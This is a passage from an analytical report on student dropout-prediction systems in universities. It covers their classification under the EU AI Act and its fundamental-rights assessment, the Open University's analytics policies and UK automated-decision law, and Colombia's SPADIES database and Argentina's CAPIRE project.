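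| Placement in a standard or slower mathematics course | (a) Access and (c) level of education | High-risk |
| Decision on progression to the second year | (c) Level of education | High-risk |
| Award or renewal of a scholarship | (a) Access | Probably high-risk |

The Commission gives an example of a system that falls outside point 3(c), an analysis of which kinds of education students pursue after secondary school. That system is not high-risk because nobody uses its results to make decisions about individuals. The same should be true of the trend report, which adds up dropout scores, even though the model calculates a score for each student.

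The dashboard resembles the learning-analytics platforms in paragraph 224, although it predicts which students will leave rather than only tracking their progress. The Commission leaves these platforms out because they support students and generally do not make final decisions about their education. That reason applies equally to a dashboard that only prompts a call.

The dashboard's classification could change if the university attached consequences to its scores. If lecturers were meant to consult the score when setting final grades, the system would resemble the learning assistant whose reports affect grades. If a flag blocked course registration until the student met an adviser, as happened at some universities in the MAAPS trial, it would determine, at least for a time, whether the student could enter a course. That arguably falls under point 3(a), even if the university intends the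 block to help the student.

The Catalan online university UOC (2023) describes a system that predicts every day which students are at risk and automatically sends them personalised messages. It reports that dropout fell in a pilot with 581 participants. Whether the Act classes the system as high-risk depends on what the messages are for, not on how well they work. If they only offer encouragement and help, the system is probably not high-risk, even though no member of staff chooses who receives them.

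Course placement is the clearest high-risk use. The draft gives the example of a tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes to educators. That tool measures ability rather than the chance of leaving, but point 3(c) still covers a dropout score if the university uses it to choose a student's level. Suggesting a slower course to the student instead might not avoid the rule. The draft excludes course recommendations made to students, but its example uses interests and goals that students supply themselves, and the institution does not use the system.

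Using the score to decide who enters the second year falls under point 3(c) for the same reason. This is true even if an examination board can overrule the score.

It is slightly less certain that point 3(a) covers using a dropout score to award scholarships. The software in the draft's example assesses financial need, whereas a dropout score would be used to predict whether the money would be well spent. The effect on a student who cannot afford to continue is the same. But a small merit prize for a wealthy student hardly determines access to university, so a university might argue that point 3(a) does not cover it. If the money is a public grant, point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers eligibility for essential public benefits, may also apply.

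A system's place among the five levels of use in the first section therefore does not determine whether it is high-risk. The high-risk class can include a score that a committee considers for an hour and exclude an automatic email.

### Why profiling alone does not make a system high-risk

This classification seems to conflict with paragraph 215 of the draft, where the European Commission writes that AI systems used in education often profile people and should "always be classified as high-risk". Risk scores are a form of profiling, so on a quick reading even the adviser's dashboard would be high-risk.

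But paragraph 215 concerns systems that are already within one of the four listed uses. Article 6(3) of the Act lets some of these out of the high-risk class if they do one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by degree level;
- improving work that a person has finished, such as correcting unclear wording in an exam;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher whose marks suddenly change;
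- preparing for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

A listed system that profiles people cannot use this exemption, so it stays high-risk. Profiling does not make an unlisted system high-risk, so the adviser's dashboard does not need the exemption if it is not on the list. This reading also fits paragraph 224 better. The Commission says there that platforms that track each student's progress should not be high-risk, which would be hard to explain if profiling alone were enough, since such platforms will often profile students.

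A placement tool that uses dropout scores needs the exemption from the high-risk rules but does not qualify for it, because it profiles students. The European Commission also does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific recommendation about a person as a preparatory task.

The draft does not apply the rule consistently. In one example, a supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI system to check. The system analyses typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts the system on the grounds that it improves finished human work. But evaluating a student's behaviour from personal data looks like profiling under the draft's definition, and profiling would rule out the exemption. It would therefore be risky for a university to rely on this example to claim the exemption for a tool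 that "confirms" an adviser's suspicion that a student is about to leave and should move to an easier course.

### Combined systems and changes of purpose

Under paragraph 75, several AI systems that together materially influence a decision about a person count as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts.

For example, one program might calculate the risk score of 0.62 and a second might recommend the slower mathematics course to everyone above 0.6. The European Commission would assess them together, as a combination that places students in courses, even if the vendor described the first as an advising tool and the second as a simple sorting step. A part is excluded only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The university would struggle to argue that the score is separable, because the recommendation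 depends on it.

A university that deploys a system can also become its provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, it takes on the provider's duties if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a university might buy a dashboard that the vendor sells only for advising and that is not high-risk, and its finance office might then start using the scores to decide who keeps a scholarship. The university would then be responsible for the technical documentation and testing of a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect. Before changing the use, it should ask whether the vendor is willing to support the new one.

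### The ban on inferring students' emotions

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the university only wants to help students. It took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

The Commission reads the ban on inferring emotions as covering only inferences from biometric data, which the draft explains as data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. A system that judges from webcam images that a student is bored, or from typing rhythm that a student is frustrated, infers emotion from biometric data and so risks falling under the ban. A system that analyses the words of a forum post does not use biometric data, so on the Commission's reading the ban does not cover it.

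Ordinary dropout models use counts of logins, clicks and late assignments to estimate a student's chance of leaving, not to infer emotions. But the European Commission treats click patterns as behavioural biometrics, like keystrokes and gait. Counting the pages a student opened should be safe, but inferring anxiety from how quickly and erratically the student clicks could be illegal.

An emotion-recognition system is still high-risk even if the medical or safety exception applies. A university that wants to use one to detect students in crisis would have to show that the system's purpose is medical or safety-related and also meet the duties for high-risk systems.

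### What high-risk status would require of a university

A university that uses a high-risk system has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. Its other main duties are:

- Human oversight. The university must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system.
- Logging. The system must record events automatically, and the university must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. For a placement tool, useful logs would show which score staff saw and when.
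- Informing students. The university must tell students that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help staff make them. The law firm Taylor Wessing includes this among deployers' duties in its summary of the Act.
- Registration. A public authority must register its use of the system in an EU database. This will normally include a public university.

Human involvement does not affect whether a system is on the list, but it is required once the system is high-risk. Article 86 also gives students a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when the decision is not fully automated.

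A university that builds its own high-risk model has more duties because it is the provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, test accuracy and, before using the system, assess whether it conforms to the Act. For education systems, the provider can carry out this assessment itself. These duties might give a small planning office that has built its own placement model good reason to use it only for trend reports.

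### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it. These deployers include bodies governed by public law and private organisations that provide public services. The Act's preamble gives education as an example of a public service, so private universities are probably covered too.

The assessment must describe how and how often the university will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, and how people will oversee it. It must also describe what the university will do if harm occurs, including how students can complain. It can build on a data-protection impact assessment, but it covers more than data. A placement model, for example, can affect rights such as education and equal treatment.

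On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which is open for consultation until 15 January 2027. Universities will have to use the final version and send the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. They must also update the information when it changes.

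Catalonia's data-protection authority, APDCAT, has tested a method for assessing how systems affect people's rights on real systems, including one that assesses learning outcomes and predicts dropout. The method has three phases: the organisation describes the system and its setting, estimates the effect on each right, and then chooses safeguards and estimates the effect again. APDCAT argues that organisations can show that the safeguards work only by comparing the risk before and after applying them.

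The scholarship example from the first section shows how this could work. With the higher threshold, automatic withdrawal takes grants from 850 students by mistake. Suppose the university has a committee hear each student first, and a trial on old cases suggests that this would prevent 650 of these mistakes. That would leave 200 students wrongly losing their grants. The university has to decide whether this is acceptable, and it must state the number in the assessment before it begins.

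Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. It uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so strong data security cannot offset a serious risk to a student's education. This is a sensible way to summarise the risks, although a university should still count the students affected where it can.

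DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025) reports that people with the right background could complete the first round of the Catalan assessment with limited effort. This is the project's own account, and it does not include the work of monitoring a system for years. Still, a university can start from the Catalan model instead of designing its own assessment. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan authority has also released a free desktop tool for these assessments.

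### The delay to December 2027

The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027. One reason was the lack of technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the expected standards, on quality management, had appeared.

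As of December 2026, a university that uses a risk score for placement or scholarships does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The Act's ban on inferring emotions already applies, and so do the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and impact assessments.

In general, the high-risk rules cover a system already in use before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. But Article 111 requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly. The European Commission's draft still gives the original cut-off date of 2 August 2026, so a university planning to rely on this exception should check the amended Act. Retraining a model each year on new students might not count as a significant design change, but rebuilding an advising score to place students in courses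 very likely would.

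## The Open University's student-data policy and British law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but since February 2026 it has had its own rules on automated decisions. They are more permissive than Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, and how they apply depends largely on whether a person really reviews the software's recommendations. The Open University is a useful test case because it has been predicting which of its students are struggling since 2014, shows the predictions to tutors, and publishes its own rules.

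### The 2014 policy and its replacement

In autumn 2014 the Open University adopted a policy on the ethical use of student data for learning analytics, the analysis of data about students to improve teaching and support. Commonwealth of Learning's *Developing Learning Design and Analytics for Student Success* calls it the first such policy at any university in the world, but Times Higher Education's *Lecturer calls for clarity in use of learning analytics* (2014) said only that the university was believed to be the first in Britain to publish one. The Times Higher Education article also reported that some students thought the data collection was "snooping".

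A guide for students, The Open University's *Using information to support student learning*, sets out the policy's eight principles. In shortened form, they are:

- Learning analytics should fit the university's core principles, such as open entry.
- The university has a responsibility to use student data for students' benefit where feasible.
- Nobody should define students wholly by their data.
- The purpose and limits of the analysis should be clear and visible.
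- The university should be open about what it collects and let students update their data.
- Students should take an active part in how the university uses analytics, including interventions.
- Models and interventions should be sound and free from bias.
- Staff should broadly accept the value of the work and develop the skills for it.

The second and third principles can conflict. A university may feel obliged to act on every warning because it has a duty to use its data, but wariness of stereotyping will sometimes lead it to hold back. The guide acknowledges that some students will never follow the typical pattern, but leaves staff to work out what to do about it.

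The policy covered data on "characteristics", which students provide at registration and update later, and "behaviours", which the university derives from how they study. The university did not use all the data it held. The guide gives religion and sexual orientation as examples of information whose use the law restricted.

The university called its approach "informed consent", but students gave their consent by registering, so they could refuse only by studying elsewhere. The guide mentions a consultation on other options. Prinsloo and Slade (2015), in *Student privacy self-management*, wrote that such policies left the question of opting out unresolved, although student representatives in an earlier consultation had clearly expected a choice.

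The university later stopped presenting this as consent. The Open University's *Student Privacy Notice* (2024) gives "public task" as the legal basis for analysing data to identify students who may need support. This is more accurate, since students never had much choice, and it gives them a right to object. But the notice also lists identifying and contacting such students among the activities necessary for their contract with the university, to which the right to object does not apply. A student who asked the university to stop scoring them could not tell from the notice whether the university would have to consider the request.

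The Open University's *Data Ethics Policy* replaced its 2014 policy in July 2023. It applies to AI, machine learning and other large-scale data science "intended to drive action targeted at selected individuals" or groups. Data collected solely for research go through a separate ethics process. An analyst could therefore build a model of past dropouts under the research rules, but would need to follow the new policy before anyone used the model to choose which students to call.

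Staff who propose such a use must assess its ethical impact. A Data Ethics Group grants or withholds a "favourable opinion" on proposals referred to it, and the University Secretary accepts or rejects any risks that remain. The process still relies on someone noticing that the use has changed and reporting it.

The new policy replaces the old eight principles with four: transparency, explainability, accountability and fairness. These are easier to audit, but they no longer include students' active part in designing interventions or the warning against defining students by their data.

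### What OU Analyse shows tutors

OU Analyse is the university's main prediction system for tutors. Each week it estimates whether each student will submit the next assignment. Kuzilek and colleagues, who also prepared the university's public dataset, described an early version in 2015. They trained four models on past students' backgrounds and activity on the course website, and first tried them in spring 2014 on two introductory courses with about 1,500 and 3,000 students.

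Predicting whether a student will miss the next assignment has a practical advantage over predicting dropout, because a tutor finds out within weeks whether the prediction was right, and a student who misses one assignment can often still finish the course.

Tutors see the predictions on a dashboard called Early Alert Indicators, which marks students red, amber or green by risk. Jisc's *The Open University* describes an early plan for such a dashboard, in which tutors would choose how and when to intervene, then record whether they had emailed, called or chatted online. The university hoped to learn from these records which interventions worked. The Open University's *OU Analyse* reports that the team has since built a dashboard for students too, which won a university teaching award in 2025.

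In *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics* (2019), Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues studied 559 tutors on 15 courses with more than 14,000 students. The university had given 189 of the tutors access to the dashboard, and they varied widely in how much they used it. Students did best with tutors who made "average" use of the dashboard, looking at it throughout the course and contacting students it flagged. After the researchers adjusted for earlier academic performance, these students also did better than the same tutors' students had the year before, when the tutors had no predictions.

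Comparing tutors with themselves is better than comparing keen tutors with reluctant ones, but it doesn't prove the dashboard helped. Tutors chose how much to use it, and those who logged in regularly may have been putting more effort into all their teaching that year. Another reason for doubt is that the heaviest users did not get the best results. They might have had more students in difficulty, or spent time on the dashboard that would have been better spent on students.

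A smaller study by Herodotou and colleagues, also from 2019, covered 59 tutors, nine courses and 1,325 students. It also found better results where tutors engaged with the predictions, but it has the same weakness. These studies make it plausible that the system helps when tutors act on it, but they are weaker evidence than the Amsterdam trial, which compared randomly assigned groups and found no benefit.

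### Cormack's proposal to separate analysis from intervention

Andrew Cormack worked at Jisc, which provides digital services and advice to British universities. Cormack (2016) argued in *A Data Protection Framework for Learning Analytics* that universities were wrong to follow medical research in asking for consent to everything.

He argues that consent at registration works badly for several reasons besides the university's power over its students. Analysts looking for unexpected patterns can't tell students in advance what they will find or what the university will do about it, so the students' consent is poorly informed. And if disengaged students are less likely to opt in, the university will have less data about the students it most wants to help.

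Cormack therefore proposes two stages with different legal grounds. In the analysis stage, the university looks for patterns, and its legal ground is its legitimate interests. It does not need students' agreement, but it must tell them what it is doing, use no more data than necessary and weigh its interests against theirs. In the intervention stage, it applies a pattern to a particular student, which normally requires that student's consent.

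A university that wants to know which combinations of modules lead to failure has to link each student's results across modules, so it uses pseudonymised records, preferably with a separate team holding the key. It can use the findings to make one module a prerequisite for another. If it also wants to warn a student who has already chosen such a combination, it must start a separate process and ask that student first.

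The best argument for the proposal is that the request can be specific by then. A student offered a weekly statistics class in November knows what they are agreeing to, which they wouldn't if asked in September to accept "appropriate support". The proposal also leaves researchers with complete data, because nobody has to opt in to the analysis.

Cormack wrote under the EU's 1995 directive, so the legal grounds need updating. British public universities now generally rely on public task instead of legitimate interests. According to The Open University's *Student privacy notice* for 2023–24, the university had moved some of its activities from legitimate interests to public task. The safeguards Cormack describes still make sense under public task. Students also have a stronger right to object than they did under the directive.

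### What happens to students who refuse

A student who refuses an intervention gets the university's standard provision. Cormack insists on this because consent isn't freely given if refusing has serious consequences. For example, a meeting with an adviser would not be voluntary if the university blocked course registration for students who declined it.

Many students will neither give nor refuse consent to intervention. Cormack prefers a positive opt-in and does not treat silence as agreement, but a student who has stopped opening emails won't open the one that asks for consent. He objects to relying on consent for analysis because it misses disengaged students, and the same objection applies to intervention.

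The size of the problem depends on which students opt in. In the first section's example, the higher threshold flags 900 students who would leave and 850 who would stay. Suppose 30% of the first group and 60% of the second opt in. Advisers can then help only 270 of the 900 who would leave, and the share of such students among those they see falls from 51% to 35%. If the university instead contacted every flagged student and 5% of each group asked it to stop, advisers could help 855 of the 900.

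Asking permission before an ordinary phone call achieves little, because the call is itself an offer of help, which the student can decline. Consent is more useful when the intervention would change something without further action by the student, such as moving them to a different class or sharing their score with another department.

### Whether the two stages stay separate in a live system

After finding a pattern in past records, a university using an early-warning system has to score current students to find out who matches it before calling any of them. This scoring doesn't fit well into either the analysis stage or the intervention stage. In his abstract, Cormack describes pattern-matching as part of intervention, which would require consent before scoring. But he also recommends asking for consent only after analysis of a student's performance shows what help would suit them, so the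 university would have to score everyone before it knew whom to ask.

A university could ask for consent before scoring by inviting all students to switch on personalised warnings. This keeps scoring voluntary, but the consent is less specific because nobody yet knows what help each student needs, and the least engaged students will probably ignore the invitation. Alternatively, the university could score everyone on another legal ground and ask for consent only to any action that follows. The Open University relies on public task and contract as its legal grounds, and does not ask for consent at either stage.

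A weekly system also reuses data. A student's clicks in October produce a score that week and may help train next year's model. If a tutor's call persuades the student to stay, that outcome enters the training data too.

The university can still have analysts train and test models on coded records while a separate small team holds the key and sends named results only to the relevant tutors. This protects students' records from casual browsing by staff, but the university still needs a lawful basis for the scoring.

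Imperial College London's *Learning Analytics Privacy Notice* (2025) is meant to keep different uses of student data separate. It divides analytics into five "pathways", each with its own purposes, types of data and legal basis. The first covers evaluating and improving teaching. Staff who wanted to reuse data from that pathway for something else would at least have to check whether the new use belonged there. The separation depends on access controls, since a list of pathways cannot by itself stop someone copying a spreadsheet of names.

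Cormack also considers the risk that patterns drawn from very small groups may identify someone by accident. He cites a suggested minimum of 20 people but notes that regulators have sometimes accepted averages for groups as small as five. If a planning office reports dropout by course, sex and disability, some groups could easily have fewer than five people.

### What Jisc's code asks of universities

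Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics* is voluntary guidance for universities and colleges, and it shares much of Cormack's approach.

Jisc asks each institution to decide who is accountable overall for the legal, ethical and effective use of analytics. The institution should also consult students and staff, and name people responsible for particular tasks, including data collection, analysis and interventions. Without these assignments, the planning office and the tutors may each assume that the other has checked the model.

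Universities should normally ask for a student's consent before a personal intervention, usually when they propose it. Jisc allows exceptions for legal reasons, safeguarding and "other circumstances", provided that the institution states them clearly. A university worried that a student is in danger can therefore act without consent. But "other circumstances" is so broad that a university could use it to make nearly any intervention compulsory.

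Jisc also tells institutions that they need consent to collect and use "special category data", such as ethnicity. The law is less strict, because explicit consent is only one of several justifications. The Open University's notice states that the university uses special category data, together with other analytics, to identify students who need support, and does not describe this use as depending on consent. A university that follows Jisc's rule will lack these data for students who decline.

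Jisc expects qualified staff to validate and review the algorithms, understand how incomplete data affect the results, and avoid spurious correlations. This applies whether a university builds its system or buys it. A university that can't find out how a vendor's model handles missing logins will struggle to meet the standard.

Institutions should specify when they will intervene, what they will do and who will do it. They should record predictions and interventions, and review whether the interventions work. Jisc's list of interventions that need such rules includes advising a student to leave a course. Jisc also asks institutions to consider staff workload, which matters for human review because a tutor who receives too many flags will stop checking them.

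*Using Predictive Analytics to Support Students and Reduce Attrition*, an evidence review for the University of Westminster, shows how some of these questions arise when a university is buying a predictive model. It draws on 56 studies and reports to argue for using a model, but says that people must always decide what to do for each student. It leaves open whether students should see their own risk scores, but recommends clear rules on how staff may use them. The university would be wise to settle those rules before signing a contract, because it may need features that the product lacks, such as a log of which scores each tutor opened.

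### How British law replaced Article 22

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR with four new articles:

- Article 22A contains the definitions. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal effect on a person or a similarly significant one. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".
- Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data.
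- Article 22C sets out safeguards for all significant automated decisions.
- Article 22D lets ministers make further rules, including on what counts as meaningful involvement.

These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox says they do not apply to earlier decisions and describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

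In the EU, a public university can let software alone withdraw a bursary only if the decision fits one of Article 22's three exceptions. A British one may now be able to rely on its ordinary public task if the decision does not use sensitive data, though it must still show that the processing is necessary and fair. The Act also created a list of pre-approved purposes called "recognised legitimate interests", but an organisation can't use these to justify a significant automated decision.

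The safeguards are similar to those in the EU. The university must give students information about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. A student who loses a bursary can therefore demand that a person review the case, but the payments may stop before the review takes place.

The rule is stricter for significant automated decisions that rely even partly on special category data, such as ethnicity or health. The university can make such a decision only if the student explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A single disability field among 40 predictors could trigger this rule. Removing the field might avoid it, but the university should still check, separately and lawfully, whether the model wrongly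 flags disabled students more often than other students.

The most detailed official reading is ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of draft guidance that the data-protection regulator published on 31 March and consulted on until 29 May. The tests below may change, because ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, as will a call for evidence on AI agents described in Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

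### The Open University's automatic funding checks

According to its privacy notice, the Open University monitors website activity, assignments, attendance, library use and contact with the university to check whether students are still studying. The results allow funding to be released, or suspended if a student has stopped studying. The university describes this as an automated decision, which students can ask it to review through the appeals process.

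These checks establish whether someone has been studying, whereas OU Analyse predicts whether they will submit future work. The difference may matter in law. Under the ICO's draft, software doesn't make a decision of its own when it applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A rule that suspends funding after a fixed period without activity might fit that description. Weighing several kinds of activity to judge whether a student has really stopped studying looks much more like an evaluation. The university is right to treat the checks as automated decisions, because a student who reads printed materials and rarely logs in could lose funding by mistake.

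The appeals process is a safeguard, but it does not make the suspension a human decision. Under the ICO's draft, meaningful human involvement has to come before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it.

### A tutor who acts on every flag

Suppose a tutor has 20 students and the dashboard marks five of them red. The tutor contacts all five without opening their records, and does the same every week.

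In its draft, the ICO expects a reviewer to assess the decision before it applies, understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer must do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the others unreviewed. This tutor has the authority to ignore a flag but never considers whether to, so in substance the software decides whom to contact.

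The new rules apply only if the decision is also significant. Whether they apply therefore depends on what the tutor does next.

| What the tutor does | Meaningful human involvement? | Significant effect? | Do the new rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers every flagged student a call, unchecked | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| Reads each record, then decides whether to call | Yes | Usually not | No |
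| Has every flagged student's funding stopped, unchecked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads each record and hears the student, then decides about funding | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row is less certain than it looks. The ICO lists access to education among the areas where a decision may be significant, and gives personalised learning as an example. Offering a student a call is unlikely to count as significant, but if the tutor moved every flagged student to easier assignments, the effect on their grades and later choices might be significant enough.

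In the third row, the tutor's name on the form makes no difference. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their hiring tools as supporting human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved. A university could make the same mistake with a dashboard it calls "advisory".

If the third row describes what happens, the university must provide all four safeguards. If the score also uses health or ethnicity, the university needs one of the three justifications for using sensitive data. Without one, the decision is unlawful even if the student has a right of appeal. A university that believed its tutors were deciding would probably have arranged neither the safeguards nor a justification.

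British and EU law might treat a tutor who examines each case properly but still agrees with nearly every flag differently. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held that a score could itself be a decision if its recipient draws strongly on it. British courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The new British definition depends on human involvement in taking the decision, and the tutor's review probably provides enough. However, the draft requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, since a reviewer may find it hard to challenge a complex score.

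The university therefore needs evidence of the review. The ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved. For each serious decision, a useful record would show the score, what else the tutor looked at, what the student said and why the tutor agreed or disagreed. It would also show how long the review took, because five funding decisions confirmed within a minute are hard to defend, whatever the tutor wrote in the comments.

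## Colombia's national dropout system and Latin American data law

Colombia's education ministry keeps a national database, the System for the Prevention of Dropout in Higher Education Institutions (SPADIES, its Spanish acronym), which follows undergraduates from their first semester until they graduate or leave. The ministry publishes dropout rates from it, and each university can look up its own students by name. User permissions determine who can see which records, and data-protection law limits what those users may do with them.

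Colombian law gives students no specific right to have a person review an automated decision. Brazilian law gives a right to review but does not state that a person must carry it out. Chile's new law requires human intervention.

### How SPADIES follows students

Colombia's Ministerio de Educación Nacional held a public competition in 2004 and chose CEDE, an economics research centre at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, to build the system, according to the ministry's *Manual de usuario funcional SPADIES 3.0* (2017). CEDE installed the software in universities and colleges. The ministry took over the system and launched version 3.0 in 2018, according to a separate ministry account. The system's records go back to 1998.

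Institutions used to upload a file to SPADIES showing who had enrolled, graduated or been expelled, the courses students had taken and passed, and any support they had received. SPADIES now takes this data automatically from SNIES, the ministry's general database on higher education. It adds records from ICETEX, the student-loan agency, and ICFES, which runs the national school-leaving exam. The exam records include family income, the mother's education, the number of siblings and whether the student had a job at the time, so information a student gave at 16 can be used to analyse who leaves university.

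Each semester, SPADIES classes every student as active, graduated, withdrawn for disciplinary reasons or a dropout. A student who misses one semester is still classed as active but marked as absent. After two missed semesters in a row, the system classes them as a dropout, and if they enrol again, it returns them to active status.

The system also counts dropouts in three ways: from a programme, from an institution and from higher education as a whole. *SPADIES*, a set of training slides from the Ministerio de Educación Nacional, describes an imaginary student who tries art and music at one institution, psychology at a second and design at a third. The student graduates in music but still counts as a dropout from three programmes, from two institutions and, once, from the whole system. National totals now use the whole-system count. Earlier versions counted only by programme.

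Version 3.0 also changed how the annual dropout rate is calculated. Suppose 10,000 students enrol in one semester, and a year later 1,000 of them are dropouts and 1,500 have graduated. The old formula excluded graduates from the total and gave 1,000/8,500, or 11.8%. The new one includes them and gives 1,000/10,000, or 10%, for the same group of students.

A university's annual dropout rate can be much lower than its cohort rate. Pérez Pulido (2021), the director of academic analytics at the Universidad de Santander, reported an annual dropout rate of 7.26% there for the first half of 2020. Yet across the previous decade's cohorts, an average of 53% of entrants had dropped out by their tenth semester.

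National cohort figures also need careful interpretation. CEDE's *Determinantes de la Deserción* (2014) reports that 57.2% of students who entered in early 2008 did not reach the tenth semester. Slides from the Ministerio de Educación Nacional, with data to June 2026, give a cohort dropout rate of 31.22% by the tenth semester, measured in late 2022. Some of the apparent improvement probably comes from no longer counting students who changed programme or institution.

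### How the system estimates risk

CEDE used a duration model, which estimates the chance that a student leaves in a particular semester if they have not left already. If *T* is the semester in which the student leaves, this chance is

*h*(*t*) = Pr(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*).

In the logistic version of the model, the estimate comes from

ln[*h*(*t*)/(1 − *h*(*t*))] = *θ*(*t*) + *βX* + *u*.

*θ*(*t*) is the baseline for that semester, *X* is the student's recorded characteristics, and *β* contains their weights. *u* represents unrecorded differences between students, such as motivation. The model can also use students who are still enrolled, because it counts the semesters they have completed without assuming that they will graduate.

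Small differences in each semester's risk add up. If the right-hand side is −3 every semester, the student has a 4.7% chance of leaving each time and about a 38% chance of leaving within ten semesters. If a low exam score adds 0.7, the chance per semester rises to 9.1%, and the chance over ten semesters to about 62%. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore graduation.)

It is unclear whether universities can still get an estimate of each student's dropout risk from SPADIES. The 2017 manual lists estimating individual risk among the system's aims, and Pérez Pulido's slides describe it as calculating each student's risk and sorting students into groups. But the ministry's description of version 3.0 lists seven indicators, all of which are rates for groups. A university should check what its SPADIES account provides before planning an advising service around it.

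SPADIES is also slow to flag students. It classifies them as dropouts only after they have been away for two semesters. It marks them "absent" after one missed semester, and the ministry regards absent students as at risk of dropping out. But an adviser who waits for that mark will be calling students who have already stopped attending.

### What the public, universities and the ministry can see

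The manual sets out different permissions for different users.

| User | Information about groups | Information about individual students |
|---|---|---|
| Public, unregistered | Preset queries, such as the sex or family income of new students | None |
| Public, registered | Dropout and graduation rates by institution and student characteristics | None |
| University staff with an account | The same | Their own institution's students |
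| Ministry administrators | The same | Students at all institutions |

University staff can search by name or identity number and download the results. A planning officer could use the public figures to find that students with low exam scores leave one degree unusually often, then log in and download the records of current students on that degree. If the officer sends the list to an adviser, the university has used the same website both to study past records and to show staff which students to contact.

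The permissions separate each institution's records from those of other institutions, but do not distinguish statistical work from individual follow-up. The manual gives the university's "functional user" two main jobs: monitoring the quality of the institution's data and answering internal questions for academic reviewers and managers. Neither job involves advising students, yet the user can open individual records. The university therefore needs its own rule on who may pass a student's record to an adviser, and for what purpose.

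Registered members of the public can also combine several characteristics at a single institution, which could narrow the results to one or two students unless the system enforces a minimum group size.

### SPADIES in 2026

In its February list of Colombia's education databases, Fundación ExE (2026) describes SPADIES as a ministry system updated every semester, but the data analysts use can be considerably older. For example, Universidad Icesi (2025) used SPADIES figures with a 2023 cut-off in its August report.

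The ministry is also paying public institutions to develop their own ways of keeping students enrolled. Its June 2026 slides describe 55 projects from calls for proposals in 2025 and 2026, funded with 35.3 billion pesos from a development-bank loan. Early-warning systems are one of five types of project. The manual likewise describes SPADIES as an input for institutions' early-warning systems. Individual universities will therefore increasingly make the decisions about thresholds, messages and calls to students.

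Policymakers also use dropout rates to judge programmes. Agencia Atenea (2024), Bogotá's higher-education agency, reported annual dropout of 5.47% among students in the first two rounds of its Jóvenes a la E programme, compared with 13.7% in the city and 12.3% nationally. The agency concludes that the programme keeps more students in higher education. That may well be true, but the comparison is not enough to prove it, because students who apply for and win a place may differ from other students in the city.

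### A project in Argentina that studies past records

Researchers can learn from student records without following up individuals. The CAPIRE project, whose precision and recall figures appear in the first section, uses records from engineering programmes at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes how the project looks for features of the curriculum that lead students to drop out after an early failure. The project then tests curriculum changes on simulated students.

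The university had already tried tutoring, financial aid and early-warning systems, with disappointing results, so Paz mapped which courses students must pass before taking others. The longest chain has 14 courses and, according to the paper, takes at least seven semesters, which is possible only if students can take two linked courses in the same semester. A student who fails a course early in the chain cannot take the later ones, and may then lose "regular" status, which requires completing enough courses. Paz estimates that losing this status raises the risk of dropout by more than the student's poor results can explain.

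In the simulation, higher pass rates and more lenient rules had modest effects, but much larger ones when the university also shortened the chains. Some combinations of changes kept struggling students enrolled for longer without reducing dropout. These results depend on the model's assumptions about student behavior. The causal estimates, like the matched comparisons described earlier, can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

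Paz also restricted each prediction to facts the university would have known at the time. Early versions of CAPIRE had looked very accurate because they used information from later in students' degrees. Accuracy fell once Paz removed that information, but staff could act on the remaining predictors.

The description of CAPIRE's data explains when each fact becomes available, but not who gave ethics approval or how the team anonymised the records. Both matter even when nobody plans to contact students, because the recorded school background, place of origin, year of entry and course results could together identify someone.

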